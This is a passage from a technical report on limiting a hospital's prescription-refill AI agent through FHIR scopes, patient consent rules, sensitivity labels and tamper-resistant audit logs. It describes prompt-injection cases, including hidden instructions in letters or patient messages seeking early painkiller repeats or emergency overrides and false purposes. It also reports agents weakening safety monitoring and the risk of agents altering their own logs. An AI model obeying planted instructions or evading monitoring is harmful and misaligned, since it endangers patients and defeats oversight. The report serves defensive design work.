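Server rules catch only the problems someone anticipated. To catch others, the hospital can have the agent write proposals instead of orders. A MedicationRequest has fields for its status and intent, so the agent can file a prescription as a proposal. The pharmacy doesn't act on it until a pharmacist or doctor turns it into an order.

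The scope alone does not limit the agent to proposals, because `MedicationRequest.c` covers both proposals and active orders. The server also needs a rule that rejects any order from this agent. The agent can't later turn its proposal into an order, because it has no right to update records. It therefore has no part in releasing the prescription, as with an approval sent to Dr. Lee's phone.

Reviewing every prescription takes clinicians five hours a day, even at half a minute each, which is hardly enough time to open the chart. The server could instead accept the prescriptions that pass the renewal rule and hold the others as proposals. If 60 a day failed the rule, a pharmacist could spend five minutes on each in the same five hours.

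### Batches and indirect answers

SMART has no separate scope for batches, so the server has to check each request in a batch against the ordinary scopes. It also has to count each request toward the call limit. If it counted a batch of 500 reads as one call, a limit of 30 calls would allow 15,000 reads.

An agent can also infer information that its scopes seem to exclude. If the hospital removed the Condition scope, the agent could still read the prescriptions, and drugs for HIV or opioid dependence reveal the diagnosis. Filtering out those drugs would hide the diagnosis, but then the agent could not check for interactions with them.

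A search can reveal information even when it returns no records. In one PhysicianBench run, the agent searched a chart for one diagnosis code after another, and each empty result meant that the chart didn't list that code. That agent was allowed to see the diagnoses. But if a server lets a program without that permission search prescriptions by the diagnosis behind them, the program can find out whether a patient has a given diagnosis without opening the diagnosis record. To prevent this, the server has to check both the search terms and the results against the program's scopes.

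The answers can also be wrong. In the same run, a search for code E03 found nothing, although the chart listed E03.9, the code for an underactive thyroid.

### What two benchmarks of FHIR agents measured

PhysicianBench gave each agent nine tools for searching FHIR records, four for creating them and one for writing files. The agents could create prescriptions, test orders and referrals, appointments, and messages, but had no tool for updating or deleting a record. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. Software graded orders by checking the server for a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency, and a language model did much of the grading of notes and clinical reasoning.

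GPT-5.5, which had the 46% success rate, succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. It averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that searching the chart more thoroughly helped it. But Kimi-K2.6 also averaged 42 calls and completed only 17% of tasks. More calls therefore don't guarantee success, though a tight limit could still hamper a thorough agent. A refill should need fewer calls than these consultations, so a hospital could start with a low limit and raise it if the agent keeps reaching it.

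Cuturrufo and colleagues at Oracle Health AI tested agents only on reading records, using a benchmark of 18,000 tasks. In a typical task, an agent checks a claim that a patient received a vaccine at her last completed visit. It labels the claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence, and cites the records it relied on. For each question, the benchmark includes versions of the same chart that make each of the four labels correct.

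In their main experiment, the researchers varied whether the instructions told the agent that FHIR's code for a completed visit is `finished`, which an agent can easily get wrong. With this hint, GPT-5.6 Luna's share of fully correct answers, meaning those with the right label, the right records and a complete search, rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on charts with no evidence either way, its share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. The logs suggest this happened because, without the hint, the agent often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be right. With the hint, it found the visit every time but often misread what the missing record meant. The hint made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

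The researchers also adapted charts from 74 real patients, with identifying details removed. On charts with no evidence either way, GPT-5.6 Luna and the related model Terra gave the right label in 1 of 296 attempts. After the researchers fully explained how to interpret each record's status, both models were right in all 296.

These results matter for narrow scopes because a filter can create the same kind of gap. If the laboratory files a potassium result under another category, the refill agent won't find it and may conclude that nobody did the test. The hospital should therefore list the agent's scopes in the agent's instructions, along with rules for interpreting missing records. The instructions should also explain what a record proves. For example, Cuturrufo and colleagues note that a MedicationRequest shows that someone requested a drug, but not that the patient received it.

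Neither benchmark measures how often an agent reads or changes more than its task requires. Each PhysicianBench task ran on its own server with one patient's record, and the PatientFlowSynth agents had read-only tools for one chart, so no agent could open the wrong patient's file. The main scores do not count unnecessary reads. PatientFlowSynth rejects an answer that cites the whole chart, but an agent that read the whole chart and cited two records could still get full marks.

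### Whether narrow scopes make an agent safe

Narrow scopes work best against actions outside the agent's job. For example, a scanned letter might contain hidden instructions to copy every patient's chart. Tallam argues that a planted instruction fails if it needs authority the agent lacks, "regardless of how persuasive the injected content is". The refill agent's token opens only one chart, so at worst the agent exposes that chart or misuses its right to prescribe for that patient. The same limit applies to honest mistakes, and it holds even if nobody notices the attack.

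But a planted instruction can stay within the agent's permissions. For example, someone could hide a request in a patient's message for an early repeat of a strong painkiller she already takes. The agent is allowed to create that prescription, and the prescription passes the renewal rule because the drug, dose and quantity are unchanged. The hospital could add a minimum interval between renewals, which would stop this attack but not others that nobody has foreseen.

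An agent can also make errors of judgement while staying within its scopes. In the PhysicianBench run with the diagnosis searches, the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency that does not affect aldosterone. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, mistook it for the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone. She did not need the drug, and it could have raised her already high blood pressure. The agent had permission for every record it read, and `MedicationRequest.c` would have let it place the order. The renewal rule would have blocked the order because the drug was new to the patient.

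The renewal rule cannot catch an old prescription that is no longer right. If a patient's kidneys have weakened since Dr. Lee last prescribed the tablets, the renewal matches the old prescription and passes every check, even though the tablets may now harm the patient. An agent that overlooked kidney results could repeat this mistake with one patient after another, using a valid single-chart token each time. A hospital that accepts unchanged renewals automatically should therefore send a pharmacist a random sample of them, plus every renewal where a relevant laboratory result has changed.

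## Applying patient consent and sensitivity labels to the agent's requests

Suppose the patient who wants more blood pressure tablets also takes buprenorphine for opioid dependence. She gets it from a separate clinic, and the hospital holds copies of that clinic's records. She lets the hospital use her records to treat her, but she won't let anyone train AI on them, and she wants the hospital to withhold the substance-use records. The refill agent has the same scopes for her as for every other patient. To respect her wishes, the hospital's software needs her choices in a form it can evaluate, labels on the sensitive records, and a reason for each request.

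### What a Consent resource contains

FHIR records such choices in the Consent resource. HL7's *Resource Consent*, part of the draft of FHIR Release 6 (R6), allows the record to be anything from a scanned form with a date to a full set of coded rules. Only coded rules can limit an agent automatically. The refill agent's connector uses Release 4 (R4), whose main Consent fields differ slightly from those in later versions.

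| Field in R4 | What it holds | R5 and the R6 draft |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the consent is in force | Drop "proposed" and "rejected", add "not done" |
| `patient` | Whose consent it is | Call it `subject` and allow groups and practitioners |
| `provision.type` | Permit or deny | Replace it with one overall `decision` |
| `provision.period` | When the rule applies | Add a period for the whole consent |
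| `provision.actor` | The person, organisation or device concerned | Same |
| `provision.action` | What the actor may do, such as access or disclose | Same |
| `provision.purpose` | Why the actor wants the data | Same |
| `provision.securityLabel` | Which labelled records the rule covers | Same |
| `provision.provision` | Exceptions to the rule | Same |

Each provision is a rule that applies to a request only if the request matches every field the provision fills in, though one matching value per field is enough. In R4, each provision is marked as a permit or a denial. In later versions, the levels alternate, so the exceptions to a permit are denials and the exceptions to those denials are permits. R4 allows only one provision at the top level. Moehrke, in *Consent with all kinds of Provisions*, works around this limit by adding a denial only to hold more permits.

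When a request matches two conflicting provisions, the first one takes precedence. HL7 added guidance on such conflicts to the R6 draft only after its previous ballot, so software built for R4 may behave differently. Switzerland's *CHCoreConsent* also mixes versions by adding R5 fields, including `decision`, to R4 consents as extensions.

HL7 leaves enforcement of the Consent resource to the hospital's access control system, which has to find the patient's active consents, evaluate them and act on the result.

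### Purpose codes for AI

HL7's *PurposeOfUse* (2024) lists 63 codes for reasons for requesting health data. Three concern AI: `MLTRAINING` for training a model, `TREATDS` for decision support in treatment, and `PMTDS` for decision support in payment. A revision by Moehrke added them in July 2024, according to HL7's *History of changes for v3-ActReason CodeSystem*.

In *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025), Moehrke proposes checking these codes whenever an AI system requests data. The authorization server would give `MLTRAINING` only to software approved to train models, and the log would show the purpose of each access. Because the codes are separate, a patient could accept AI in her treatment but not in decisions about payment.

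A Consent can also name a specific AI system, which FHIR represents as a Device. Moehrke warns in *Consent about AI* (2026) that this is fragile. A new model would count as a new Device and need a new provision, and that provision works only if every access by the AI appears under that Device. Purpose codes, by contrast, don't need to change when the hospital replaces its model.

Some evidence suggests that patients' willingness to share information depends on the purpose. *Balancing Privacy, Trust, and Equity*, a survey at four community clinics, found that patients were more willing to share substance-use information when the need for it was clear and relevant to their treatment.

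### One patient's rule and three requests

This is the patient's consent in R4 form, without the administrative fields and the addresses of the code lists:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Consent",
  "status": "active",
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/12345" },
  "provision": {
    "type": "deny",
    "provision": [{
      "type": "permit",
      "period": { "start": "2026-12-01", "end": "2027-11-30" },
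      "purpose": [{ "code": "TREAT" }],
      "provision": [{
        "type": "deny",
        "securityLabel": [{ "code": "ETH" }]
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The outer provision denies everything. The middle one permits the use of records for treatment for one year, and the inner one withholds records labeled `ETH`, HL7's code for substance-use information. The consent has no separate provision refusing AI training because no provision permits it. When the year ends, the permission expires and the outer denial applies again.

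Three requests arrive on December 7, 2026. In the first, the refill agent searches for the patient's prescriptions and gives `TREATDS` as its purpose. The date is within the year, and `TREATDS` is a type of treatment, so the permit applies. The software then checks each result for a sensitivity label. The blood pressure tablets have none, but the buprenorphine has `ETH`.

Next, the refill agent asks for one diagnosis, opioid dependence, for the same purpose. The permit applies again, but the inner denial also applies and blocks the request. The third request comes from a different agent, which collects laboratory results to train a model. The request's purpose is `MLTRAINING`, which the permit does not cover, so the outer denial applies even though the results are not sensitive.

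| Request | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=12345` | `TREATDS` | Returns the blood pressure tablets, withholds the buprenorphine |
| `GET /Condition/901` | `TREATDS` | Refused |
| `GET /Observation?patient=12345` | `MLTRAINING` | Refused |

The consent check comes on top of the scopes and can only narrow them.

HL7 arranges the purpose codes in a hierarchy, and a permit for one code extends to the codes below it, so `TREAT` covers `TREATDS`. `MLTRAINING` sits under `HOPERAT`, the code for healthcare operations. If the patient later permitted operations, thinking of quality reviews, she would also permit AI training without meaning to, unless the hospital added an explicit denial.

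Denials extend in the other direction, to the codes above. This makes sense for confidentiality levels, which HL7 uses as its example, because a patient who withholds restricted records also withholds very restricted ones. But if software applied the rule literally to purposes, a denial of `TREATDS` would also deny `TREAT`, and Dr. Lee could not open the chart. A hospital should test how its software handles such denials before it offers patients a way to refuse AI.

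It should also check which kinds of rule its software supports. IHE, which publishes guides to using health data standards together, defines basic, intermediate and advanced consents. Moehrke's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)* puts rules about purpose at the intermediate level and data segmentation, which depends on sensitivity labels, at the advanced level. A product that supported only basic and intermediate consents could refuse the training agent but would show the refill agent the buprenorphine.

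### The Permission resource

A Consent records a person's choice, including who agreed and when. HL7's *Permission* describes a resource that holds only access rules, whether or not they come from a patient. A hospital could use a Permission for a general policy, such as a ban on AI agents reading psychotherapy notes. It could also convert a patient's Consent into a Permission and send that to the enforcement point, which then would not need the full Consent.

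Permission has a flat list of rules instead of nested exceptions, and a field called `combining` that sets how conflicts are resolved. The patient's choices would need two rules: a permit for treatment and a denial for records labeled `ETH`. With `combining` set to `deny-overrides`, the denial prevails regardless of the order of the rules. A permit can also include limits, such as fields to remove before release or duties for the recipient.

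HL7 included an early version of the Permission resource in R5. For R6, HL7's *Data Access Policies* places Permission in a separate guide and warns that the material is still in development. The link between Permission and Consent is also unsettled. An example in HL7's *Consent*, a page of the same guide, connects the two resources through a field that the R6 draft has since deleted. A hospital setting up an agent now should therefore write its patients' rules as Consent resources.

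### How a record gets its sensitivity label

The inner denial works only if the buprenorphine prescription has the label. Moehrke recalls in *segmenting sensitive health topics* (2019) that people once expected clinicians to tag sensitive facts as they recorded them, an unreasonable expectation that clinicians never met. Hospitals therefore have large databases that nobody has assessed for sensitivity.

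The alternative is a Security Labeling Service, software that examines records and assigns the labels. It might look for codes on a list, analyse the text of notes, or use machine learning. For buprenorphine, a list of drug codes would be enough. In other cases the label depends on where the record came from. Any record from an addiction clinic, for example, is sensitive whatever its contents.

The service can label each record when someone creates or changes it, or wait until someone requests it. Labelling in advance means less repeated work, but the labels go out of date when the hospital changes its mind about what is sensitive. Moehrke prefers labelling at the time of the request, in this order:

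1. The authorization server makes a first decision from the client, the user, the role and the purpose.
2. The FHIR server gathers the records.
3. The labelling service marks the sensitive ones.
4. The enforcement point compares the marks with the permission and removes what the requester may not see.
5. It replaces the specific marks with a general confidentiality level, such as normal or restricted, and sends the reply.

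The refill agent would trigger the service 7,200 times a day. A hospital that finds this too slow could store the labels and rescan the database after each change of policy.

FHIR has a place for labels on every resource, in a field called `meta.security`. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* (2023) adds ways to record who assigned a label and which policy or consent it comes from, and to label only part of a record. The guide does not decide what is sensitive. It also quotes HL7's caution that labels work best where all the parties have agreed to obey them, since a label is only a code until someone's software acts on it. (HL7 uses the same field to mark data that AI helped to write, which is a separate matter from sensitivity.)

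### Letting a consent service decide

A patient's records are usually spread over several organisations, and each would need a current copy of her choices. HL7's Scalable Consent Management guide, which went to ballot in January 2026, describes a system in which a consent service decides whether to allow a disclosure and each disclosure is recorded. When the refill agent requests data, the hospital's server would send the request details to this service and release or withhold the data based on its decision. The guide covers only privacy consents, according to HL7's *StructureDefinition FASTConsent*, so it does not cover consent to join a study or have an operation.

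HL7's *FASTConsentAuditEvent* requires the audit record to identify the patient, the client, the user, the user's organisation, the service that made the decision and the consent it consulted, and to state the outcome. An overseer who wants to know why the refill agent saw a prescription can then look up the consent behind the decision. The people and organisations need identifiers that work outside the hospital, because the record may be sent to other consent servers.

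The record can also include the token's unique number. The refill agent's sample token has no such number, so the hospital would have to add one. This would be worth doing because the ballot version of HL7's record lets the client be a person or an organisation but not a device, so the refill agent might appear only as "the hospital". The token number would then be the way to trace the request back to the agent. IHE's *AuthZconsent* (2024), on which HL7 based the record, does allow devices.

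### How widely hospitals use this, and how accurate the labels are

No good count seems to exist of the hospitals that enforce machine-readable consent, and most of the evidence comes from pilots and national specifications. *Consent Codes* describes two American demonstrations, one at a 2017 conference and one by the research network REACHnet, that matched patients' coded choices with researchers' requests. *A FHIR has been lit on gICS* (Bialke, Geidel and colleagues, 2022) reports on the exchange of FHIR consents across a large network of university medicine in Germany. New Zealand has published a consent format for its shared health record (Health New Zealand's *SDHRConsent*, 2026), but this does not show that any server refuses requests because of it.

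Many patients will therefore have no coded consent, so the hospital needs a default policy for them. HL7 notes that such policies often allow data use only for treatment. That default would allow the refill agent's requests and block the training agent's.

Error rates for automatic labelling are also hard to find, and a rate from one hospital may not hold at another where staff use different codes and write notes differently. Labelling requires agreement on what counts as sensitive. *Physicians' Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* asked physicians to sort health concepts into HL7's categories, and notes that patients have wanted to restrict information on subjects as varied as genetic diseases, violence and demographic details.

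Even a small error rate per record means a larger risk for a patient with many records. Suppose the service misses 5% of substance-use records, and a patient has ten that the agent can read. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If 60 of the day's 600 patients have ten such records each, the agent could see a record it shouldn't for about 24 of them. Real errors tend to cluster, since one drug missing from a list exposes the records of every patient who takes it.

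A hospital can measure its own rate by having clinicians pick out substance-use records by hand and checking how many the service labelled. It would need a random sample of about 460 such records to estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points. It should also count the ordinary records that the service labelled by mistake, because mistaken labels hide information the agent needs.

### Sensitive facts in notes and in other records

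A label normally covers a whole record, but a note about blood pressure may mention opioid dependence in one line. The hospital must then either withhold a useful note or reveal that line. The refill agent doesn't raise this problem with notes, because it has no scope to read them. But prescriptions also have text fields, and one might contain "started after detox". The hospital could label that part of the record, if its software supports partial labels, or it could remove the text fields from everything it sends to this agent. Removing them is more reliable, though the agent would also lose remarks such as "patient cannot swallow large tablets".

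A drug list can reveal a diagnosis, so the labelling service also has to label drugs, laboratory tests and appointments that point to a sensitive condition. Hospitals should block searches by label, because even the number of results for `ETH`, the substance-use label, would reveal whether a patient has such records. They should also keep agents from reading Consent resources, since a rule that withholds substance-use records suggests that the patient has some. These measures don't prevent all inference, because an unexplained gap in a chart can also suggest that something was withheld.

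### An agent that states a false purpose

Purpose codes rely on the requester to give the true reason. Moehrke acknowledges this and replies that health care already relies on the same trust elsewhere. For its own agents, such as the refill agent, a hospital can instead set the purpose at registration, have the authorization server put that purpose in each token, and ignore any purpose the model supplies. This prevents a manipulated model from passing off a request as an emergency.

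This doesn't stop someone from reading data for treatment and later training a model on it. The stated purpose was true when the request was made, so no check at the enforcement point could have caught the later use. An outside agent is even harder to control, because the hospital must rely on whoever registered it.

### Emergency override

Hospitals let clinicians override a restriction in an emergency, which is called "breaking the glass". HL7's code for this, `BTG`, comes under emergency treatment, which comes under `TREAT`, so the patient's permit covers it. But the inner denial still applies, so a doctor treating her while she is unconscious would not see the buprenorphine. To let the doctor see it, the consent needs one more level, a permit for `BTG` inside the denial of `ETH`. Some patients would want that, as the opinions on sharing in the focus groups of *Perspectives on Health Data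 Sharing Among Patients* included an exception for emergencies.

The refill agent should never be able to use the override. A renewal is not an emergency, and if software could trigger the override, an attacker could try to do so by hiding instructions in a message. An agent that summarises charts for emergency department doctors may have the greatest need for the withheld records. In that case, a doctor can use the override under her own name, and the authorization server can then give the agent a short-lived token for that one patient.

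### Data that has already left the server

The server can't take back a record it has sent. If the refill agent uses a model on another company's computers, the prescriptions go there too. When the patient withdraws her consent, the server refuses the next request, but the existing copies remain.

HL7's *Residual* shows how a sender could attach a Permission to the data, for example to forbid further disclosure without the patient's consent or to limit use to one year. HL7 warns against this if the sender does not trust the recipient to enforce the rules. Moehrke makes the same point about his own extension for such limits. In one of his examples, the extension permits training only on data without identifying details. The hospital should not send the data if it can't rely on the recipient to remove those details.

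In practice, the hospital can release less data to the refill agent and use a contract with the model's provider to protect the data it does release. The contract can forbid training on that data and set a date for deleting it, and the hospital can audit the provider. Running the model on the hospital's own machines avoids sending data to the provider, but copies in the agent's logs remain a problem.

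### When withheld records make the agent's advice unsafe

Suppose the patient now asks for a repeat of diazepam, a sedative that can slow her breathing dangerously when taken with buprenorphine. The refill agent can't see the buprenorphine because the hospital withheld it to protect her privacy. Her diazepam dose hasn't changed, so the prescription passes the renewal rule despite the danger.

A doctor with the same incomplete chart could make the same mistake, but she might ask the patient. An agent may not, and in the PatientFlowSynth tests some models misread gaps in a chart unless their instructions explained them. Patients in the focus groups also disagreed about the trade-off. Some wanted to limit what each professional sees, while others thought good treatment required a complete record.

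If the server notifies the agent only when a list is incomplete, the notice reveals that the patient is withholding something. Putting the notice on every list avoids this, but then the agent can't use it to tell which lists are incomplete.

A better solution is to run a separate interaction check inside the hospital's system. The check reads the full drug list, including the buprenorphine, and the hospital tells the agent only that it has held the prescription for a pharmacist. If 60 renewals a day already go to a pharmacist for other reasons, the agent can't infer why this one did. The patient's rule as written would also block the interaction check, so the hospital would have to ask her for an exception and explain why it needs one.

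The hospital can test the arrangement with a method from *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*. The researchers showed clinicians a case without telling them that a patient had removed information from it, and then revealed the hidden items. A hospital could give the agent invented charts with and without the hidden items and count how often those items change its decision.

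If the patient refuses the exception, the hospital can send every patient's diazepam renewals to a pharmacist. The pharmacist can then ask her what else she takes, as he would ask any patient.

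## Logging the agent's actions

If a diazepam renewal gets past the pharmacist, the hospital will want to know what the refill agent read, what it wrote and on whose authority. FHIR records this in AuditEvents, each of which describes one action on a system. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* gives the record's main purpose as keeping a security log, for example to detect intrusions and inappropriate use.

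### The fields of an AuditEvent

These are the main AuditEvent fields in FHIR Release 4, with the values for a new prescription from the refill agent. In an AuditEvent, `agent` means any participant, including people, organisations and ordinary software.

| Field | What it holds | Value for a new prescription |
|---|---|---|
| `type`, `subtype` | The kind of event | A FHIR request, "create" |
| `action` | A letter for create, read, update, delete or execute | `C` |
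| `recorded` | When the system wrote the entry | 09:00:41 on December 1, 2026 |
| `outcome` | Whether the action succeeded | `0`, for success |
| `agent` | Everyone and everything that took part | Dr. Lee, the refill agent, the FHIR server |
| `source` | The system that reported the event | The FHIR server |
| `entity` | The records touched, or the search sent | The prescription and the patient |

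HL7 requires few of these fields. An entry must have a type, a time, a source and at least one participant, with a yes-or-no value for whether that participant started the action. It can omit the action, the outcome, the participant's name and the record involved. A vendor can therefore support AuditEvent and still produce a log that is useless for investigating an agent.

The log should also cover more than data requests. HL7's list of security events includes logins, access decisions, software installation and changes to policy rules. The refill agent's log should therefore have an entry whenever someone edits the renewal rule or installs a new version of the connector. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a prescription that breaks today's rule might not know that the rule was looser when the agent wrote the prescription.

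### The same renewal under two logins

The entry below is the server's record of one new prescription. It leaves out the addresses of the code lists and gives some codes as plain text.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "type": { "code": "rest" },
  "subtype": [{ "code": "create" }],
  "action": "C",
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T09:00:41Z",
  "outcome": "0",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "user" },
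      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "dr-lee" } },
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": ["urn:token:7f3a"],
      "purposeOfUse": [{ "text": "TREATDS" }]
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "client" },
      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "refill-agent" } },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "server" },
      "who": { "display": "fhir.hospital.example" },
      "requestor": false
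    }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "display": "fhir.hospital.example" } },
  "entity": [
    { "what": { "reference": "MedicationRequest/9041/_history/1" } },
    { "what": { "reference": "Patient/12345" } },
    { "what": { "identifier": { "value": "req-58c1" } } }
  ]
}
```

The hospital now gives each of its tokens a unique number, and the `policy` field holds the number of the delegated token. The reference to the prescription ends in a version number, as HL7 recommends, so an investigator can retrieve the prescription as the agent wrote it even if a pharmacist has since corrected it. The last `entity` holds a number that identifies this one request.

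Readers of the log should take the `requestor` field to mean the person whose authority the agent used. IHE notes that an event can have several participants but only one initiator, and its pattern for access tokens requires the initiator to be the user. Dr. Lee is therefore the requestor even if she was asleep at nine o'clock.

If the agent borrows Dr. Lee's login instead, the list of participants shrinks to this:

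```json
"agent": [
  { "who": { "identifier": { "value": "dr-lee" } }, "requestor": true },
  { "who": { "display": "fhir.hospital.example" }, "requestor": false }
]
```

This entry is valid FHIR, but a search of the log for everything the refill agent did in December finds nothing. The optional `network` field might help if the agent runs on a machine with its own address, but not if it runs on Dr. Lee's workstation.

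Some national specifications already identify each participant separately. For example, the ballot version of fhir.ch's *CH EPR FHIR (R4)* (2024), for Switzerland's electronic patient record, has separate entries for the client application, the server and the main user.

### The IHE audit patterns

IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* makes AuditEvent stricter. Version 1.1.4, which IHE released in October 2025 for trial use, has one pattern for each kind of FHIR request (create, read, update, delete and search). Each pattern has a second form that also requires the patient's identity. A hospital that wants to list every action on one patient's chart should require that form.

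IHE encourages both the client and the server to log each event. HL7 expects the duplicate entries this creates and considers them useful, because a missing entry or a conflict between the two can reveal a security problem.

For searches, the server stores the query, such as `MedicationRequest?patient=12345`. If it stores nothing else, an investigator has to rerun the search to find out what the agent received, and the chart may have changed since. For the refill agent, the server could also store the version number of each record it returned. The log entries would be longer, but the hospital could check whether a patient's allergy list was empty when the agent read it last month.

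The patterns for access tokens matter most for agents. In *Audit*, a discussion among FHIR developers, Moehrke (2019) explained that the log entry for any action stays the same, except that the security software adds one more participant to describe the token. IHE now has three versions of this addition.

| Pattern | When to use it | What the entry keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | The logging system can't read the token | At most 32 characters from the end of the token |
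| Minimal | Investigators can look up the rest later | Issuer, user, role, purpose, client and token number |
| Comprehensive | Investigators can't look anything up later | Also the user's name and organisation, and details of the consent |

None of them stores the whole token, so nobody can steal a working one from the log.

IHE's list of token fields to copy into the log has no row for the `act` claim, where Token Exchange puts the agent's name, and it assigns the scopes no place in the log entry. The entry does include the client's identifier, so it identifies the refill agent if the hospital registered that agent as a separate client. If one registration covers many agents on a platform, the entry identifies only the platform. IHE's pattern permits extra participants in an entry, so a hospital can have its server add one with the name from `act`.

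An investigator has to look up the token number in the authorization server's log to find the scopes. IHE assumes that this log exists. In the 2019 discussion, Grahame Grieve, one of FHIR's original designers, admitted that his own server did not record which scopes a user had chosen, and said that it should. The hospital also has to keep the authorization server's log for as long as the FHIR server's, so that investigators can still look up the token numbers.

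IHE requires the token number only in the user's part of the entry, but some jobs, such as a nightly count of expiring prescriptions, have no user. For these jobs, the pattern allows the hospital to put the number in the client's part instead.

### What an AuditEvent leaves out

The sample entry shows that the refill agent created prescription 9041 with Dr. Lee's authority. It does not include the patient's message, the instructions the hospital gave the model, or the model's reply. `TREATDS` gives a category of reason, but not the agent's specific reasons for renewing this prescription. The client identifier also stays the same when the hospital switches to a different language model.

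The server doesn't log actions that the agent considered and rejected. Suppose the agent reads a patient's chart, notices a high potassium result and decides not to renew her tablets. The server logs 12 reads and no write. The log would look the same if the agent had crashed, or if it had misread the result and wrongly refused the renewal. Access rules make this gap more serious because they mostly stop harmful writes and do little to prevent the harm a patient can suffer from going without her tablets.

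The missing information exists only in the agent's application, which sends the prompts to the model and receives its output. The application can record the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is only limited evidence of what caused the model's decision.

### Joining the server's log to the agent's record

The two records need a shared identifier to connect them. IHE uses an HTTP header called `X-Request-Id`, and recommends that the client and server each copy its value into their audit entries. For the refill agent, this would work as follows.

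1. The model chooses the tool for creating a prescription.
2. The connector generates the number `req-58c1` and saves it with the tool call and the prompt that led to it.
3. The connector sends the FHIR request with `req-58c1` in the header.
4. The server saves `req-58c1` in the AuditEvent.

A pharmacist who questions prescription 9041 can then find its AuditEvent and use the number there to look up the prompt in the application's record. The connector should generate this number because the model might repeat or invent one. The server should also add its own number in case a faulty client sends the same value twice.

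Giving each request its own number still leaves 13 separate entries for each renewal. If the hospital issues one token per renewal, the entries can be grouped by token number. A renewal that needs more than one token needs another identifier for the whole job. In the 2019 discussion, the developer Michele Mottini described a system that generates a session number at login and attaches it to every later action, which also groups the entries.

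| Log | What it adds | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Dr. Lee's approval, the scopes, the `act` claim | Token number |
| Agent's application | Instructions, patient's message, model output, tool calls | Token and request numbers |
| FHIR server | The record touched, the outcome | Token and request numbers |

### MedLog

The application's record has no accepted format in health care. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one called MedLog, first published in October 2025. They point out that the audit logs of health record systems do not capture the use of AI models. MedLog creates one record each time software calls a model, with nine fields:

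- the header, which has the time and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user or program that called it
- the target, usually a patient
- the inputs, including prompts
- internal artifacts, such as reasoning text and retrieved documents
- the outputs that people see
- the outcome for the patient, if known
- feedback from users

The header can include an ID for the whole run and the ID of the event that led to this one, so an investigator can follow a chain of model calls. The application sends its first message when the call starts, so a record exists even if the model then fails. This message goes to an address that accepts new data but returns none. Later messages add the output and, perhaps weeks afterwards, the outcome.

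A revised version of the paper reports four pilots.

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicted organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

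The Bern pilot is the best argument for this kind of log. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory result grew older. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for improvement when it only reflected old data. The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their test data excluded time points with missing measurements. Staff had also complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the records, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those to doctors.

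In San Diego, the software asked a language model the same questions several times. The model's answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when it had to identify infections from free-text notes. An AuditEvent would have shown which notes the software opened, but not that the model's answers differed.

None of the four pilots logged an AI agent that chose its own actions. The San Diego pilot came closest, with a fixed sequence of questions. Noori and colleagues list agents among the work still to do, because one request to an agent can set off many model and tool calls. They also warn that a log of only the cases a system flags as risky will miss slow, ordinary failures, and that it cannot cover a chatbot on a doctor's own phone.

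### Why the agent should not control the log

The application's record helps explain an action, but a hospital can't rely on it alone to prove what happened. A bug can drop entries, and an attacker who takes over the application can delete them. The agent itself may also interfere with the record. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

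The FHIR server's log is a more reliable record than the agent application's because the server records the request it actually received. HL7 says servers would not generally let anyone update or delete AuditEvents, since that would compromise the log.

The hospital still has to ensure that the agent's permissions don't cover the log. A scope such as `system/*.cruds` includes AuditEvent, so requesting it means requesting permission to delete log entries. The refill agent's five scopes don't include AuditEvent. If the agent's application submits its own log entries, it should use a separate credential that can only create them. The server should also fill in the `source` field itself, because otherwise the application could submit entries that name the server as their source.

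Administrators of the FHIR server could still change its log. The hospital can reduce that risk by copying each entry at once to a separate store with different administrators. IHE's patterns rely on an older IHE profile, ATNA, for sending and retrieving entries. The store can also link its entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

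`hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ)`

`eₙ` is entry number n, `H` is the hash function and `+` joins the two texts. If someone edits entry 100, its fingerprint and every later one change. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the hospital should send the latest one to an outside party, perhaps once a day. If someone then edited an older entry, the recalculated fingerprints would no longer match the outside copy.

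A hospital also has to decide what happens when logging fails. Noori and colleagues recommend that logging never delay a model's output or an alert, which makes sense for an intensive care alarm. But a blood pressure prescription renewal can wait an hour, so the server should refuse any write from the refill agent that it can't log, while handling clinicians' own requests as usual.

### The IETF draft on auditing agents

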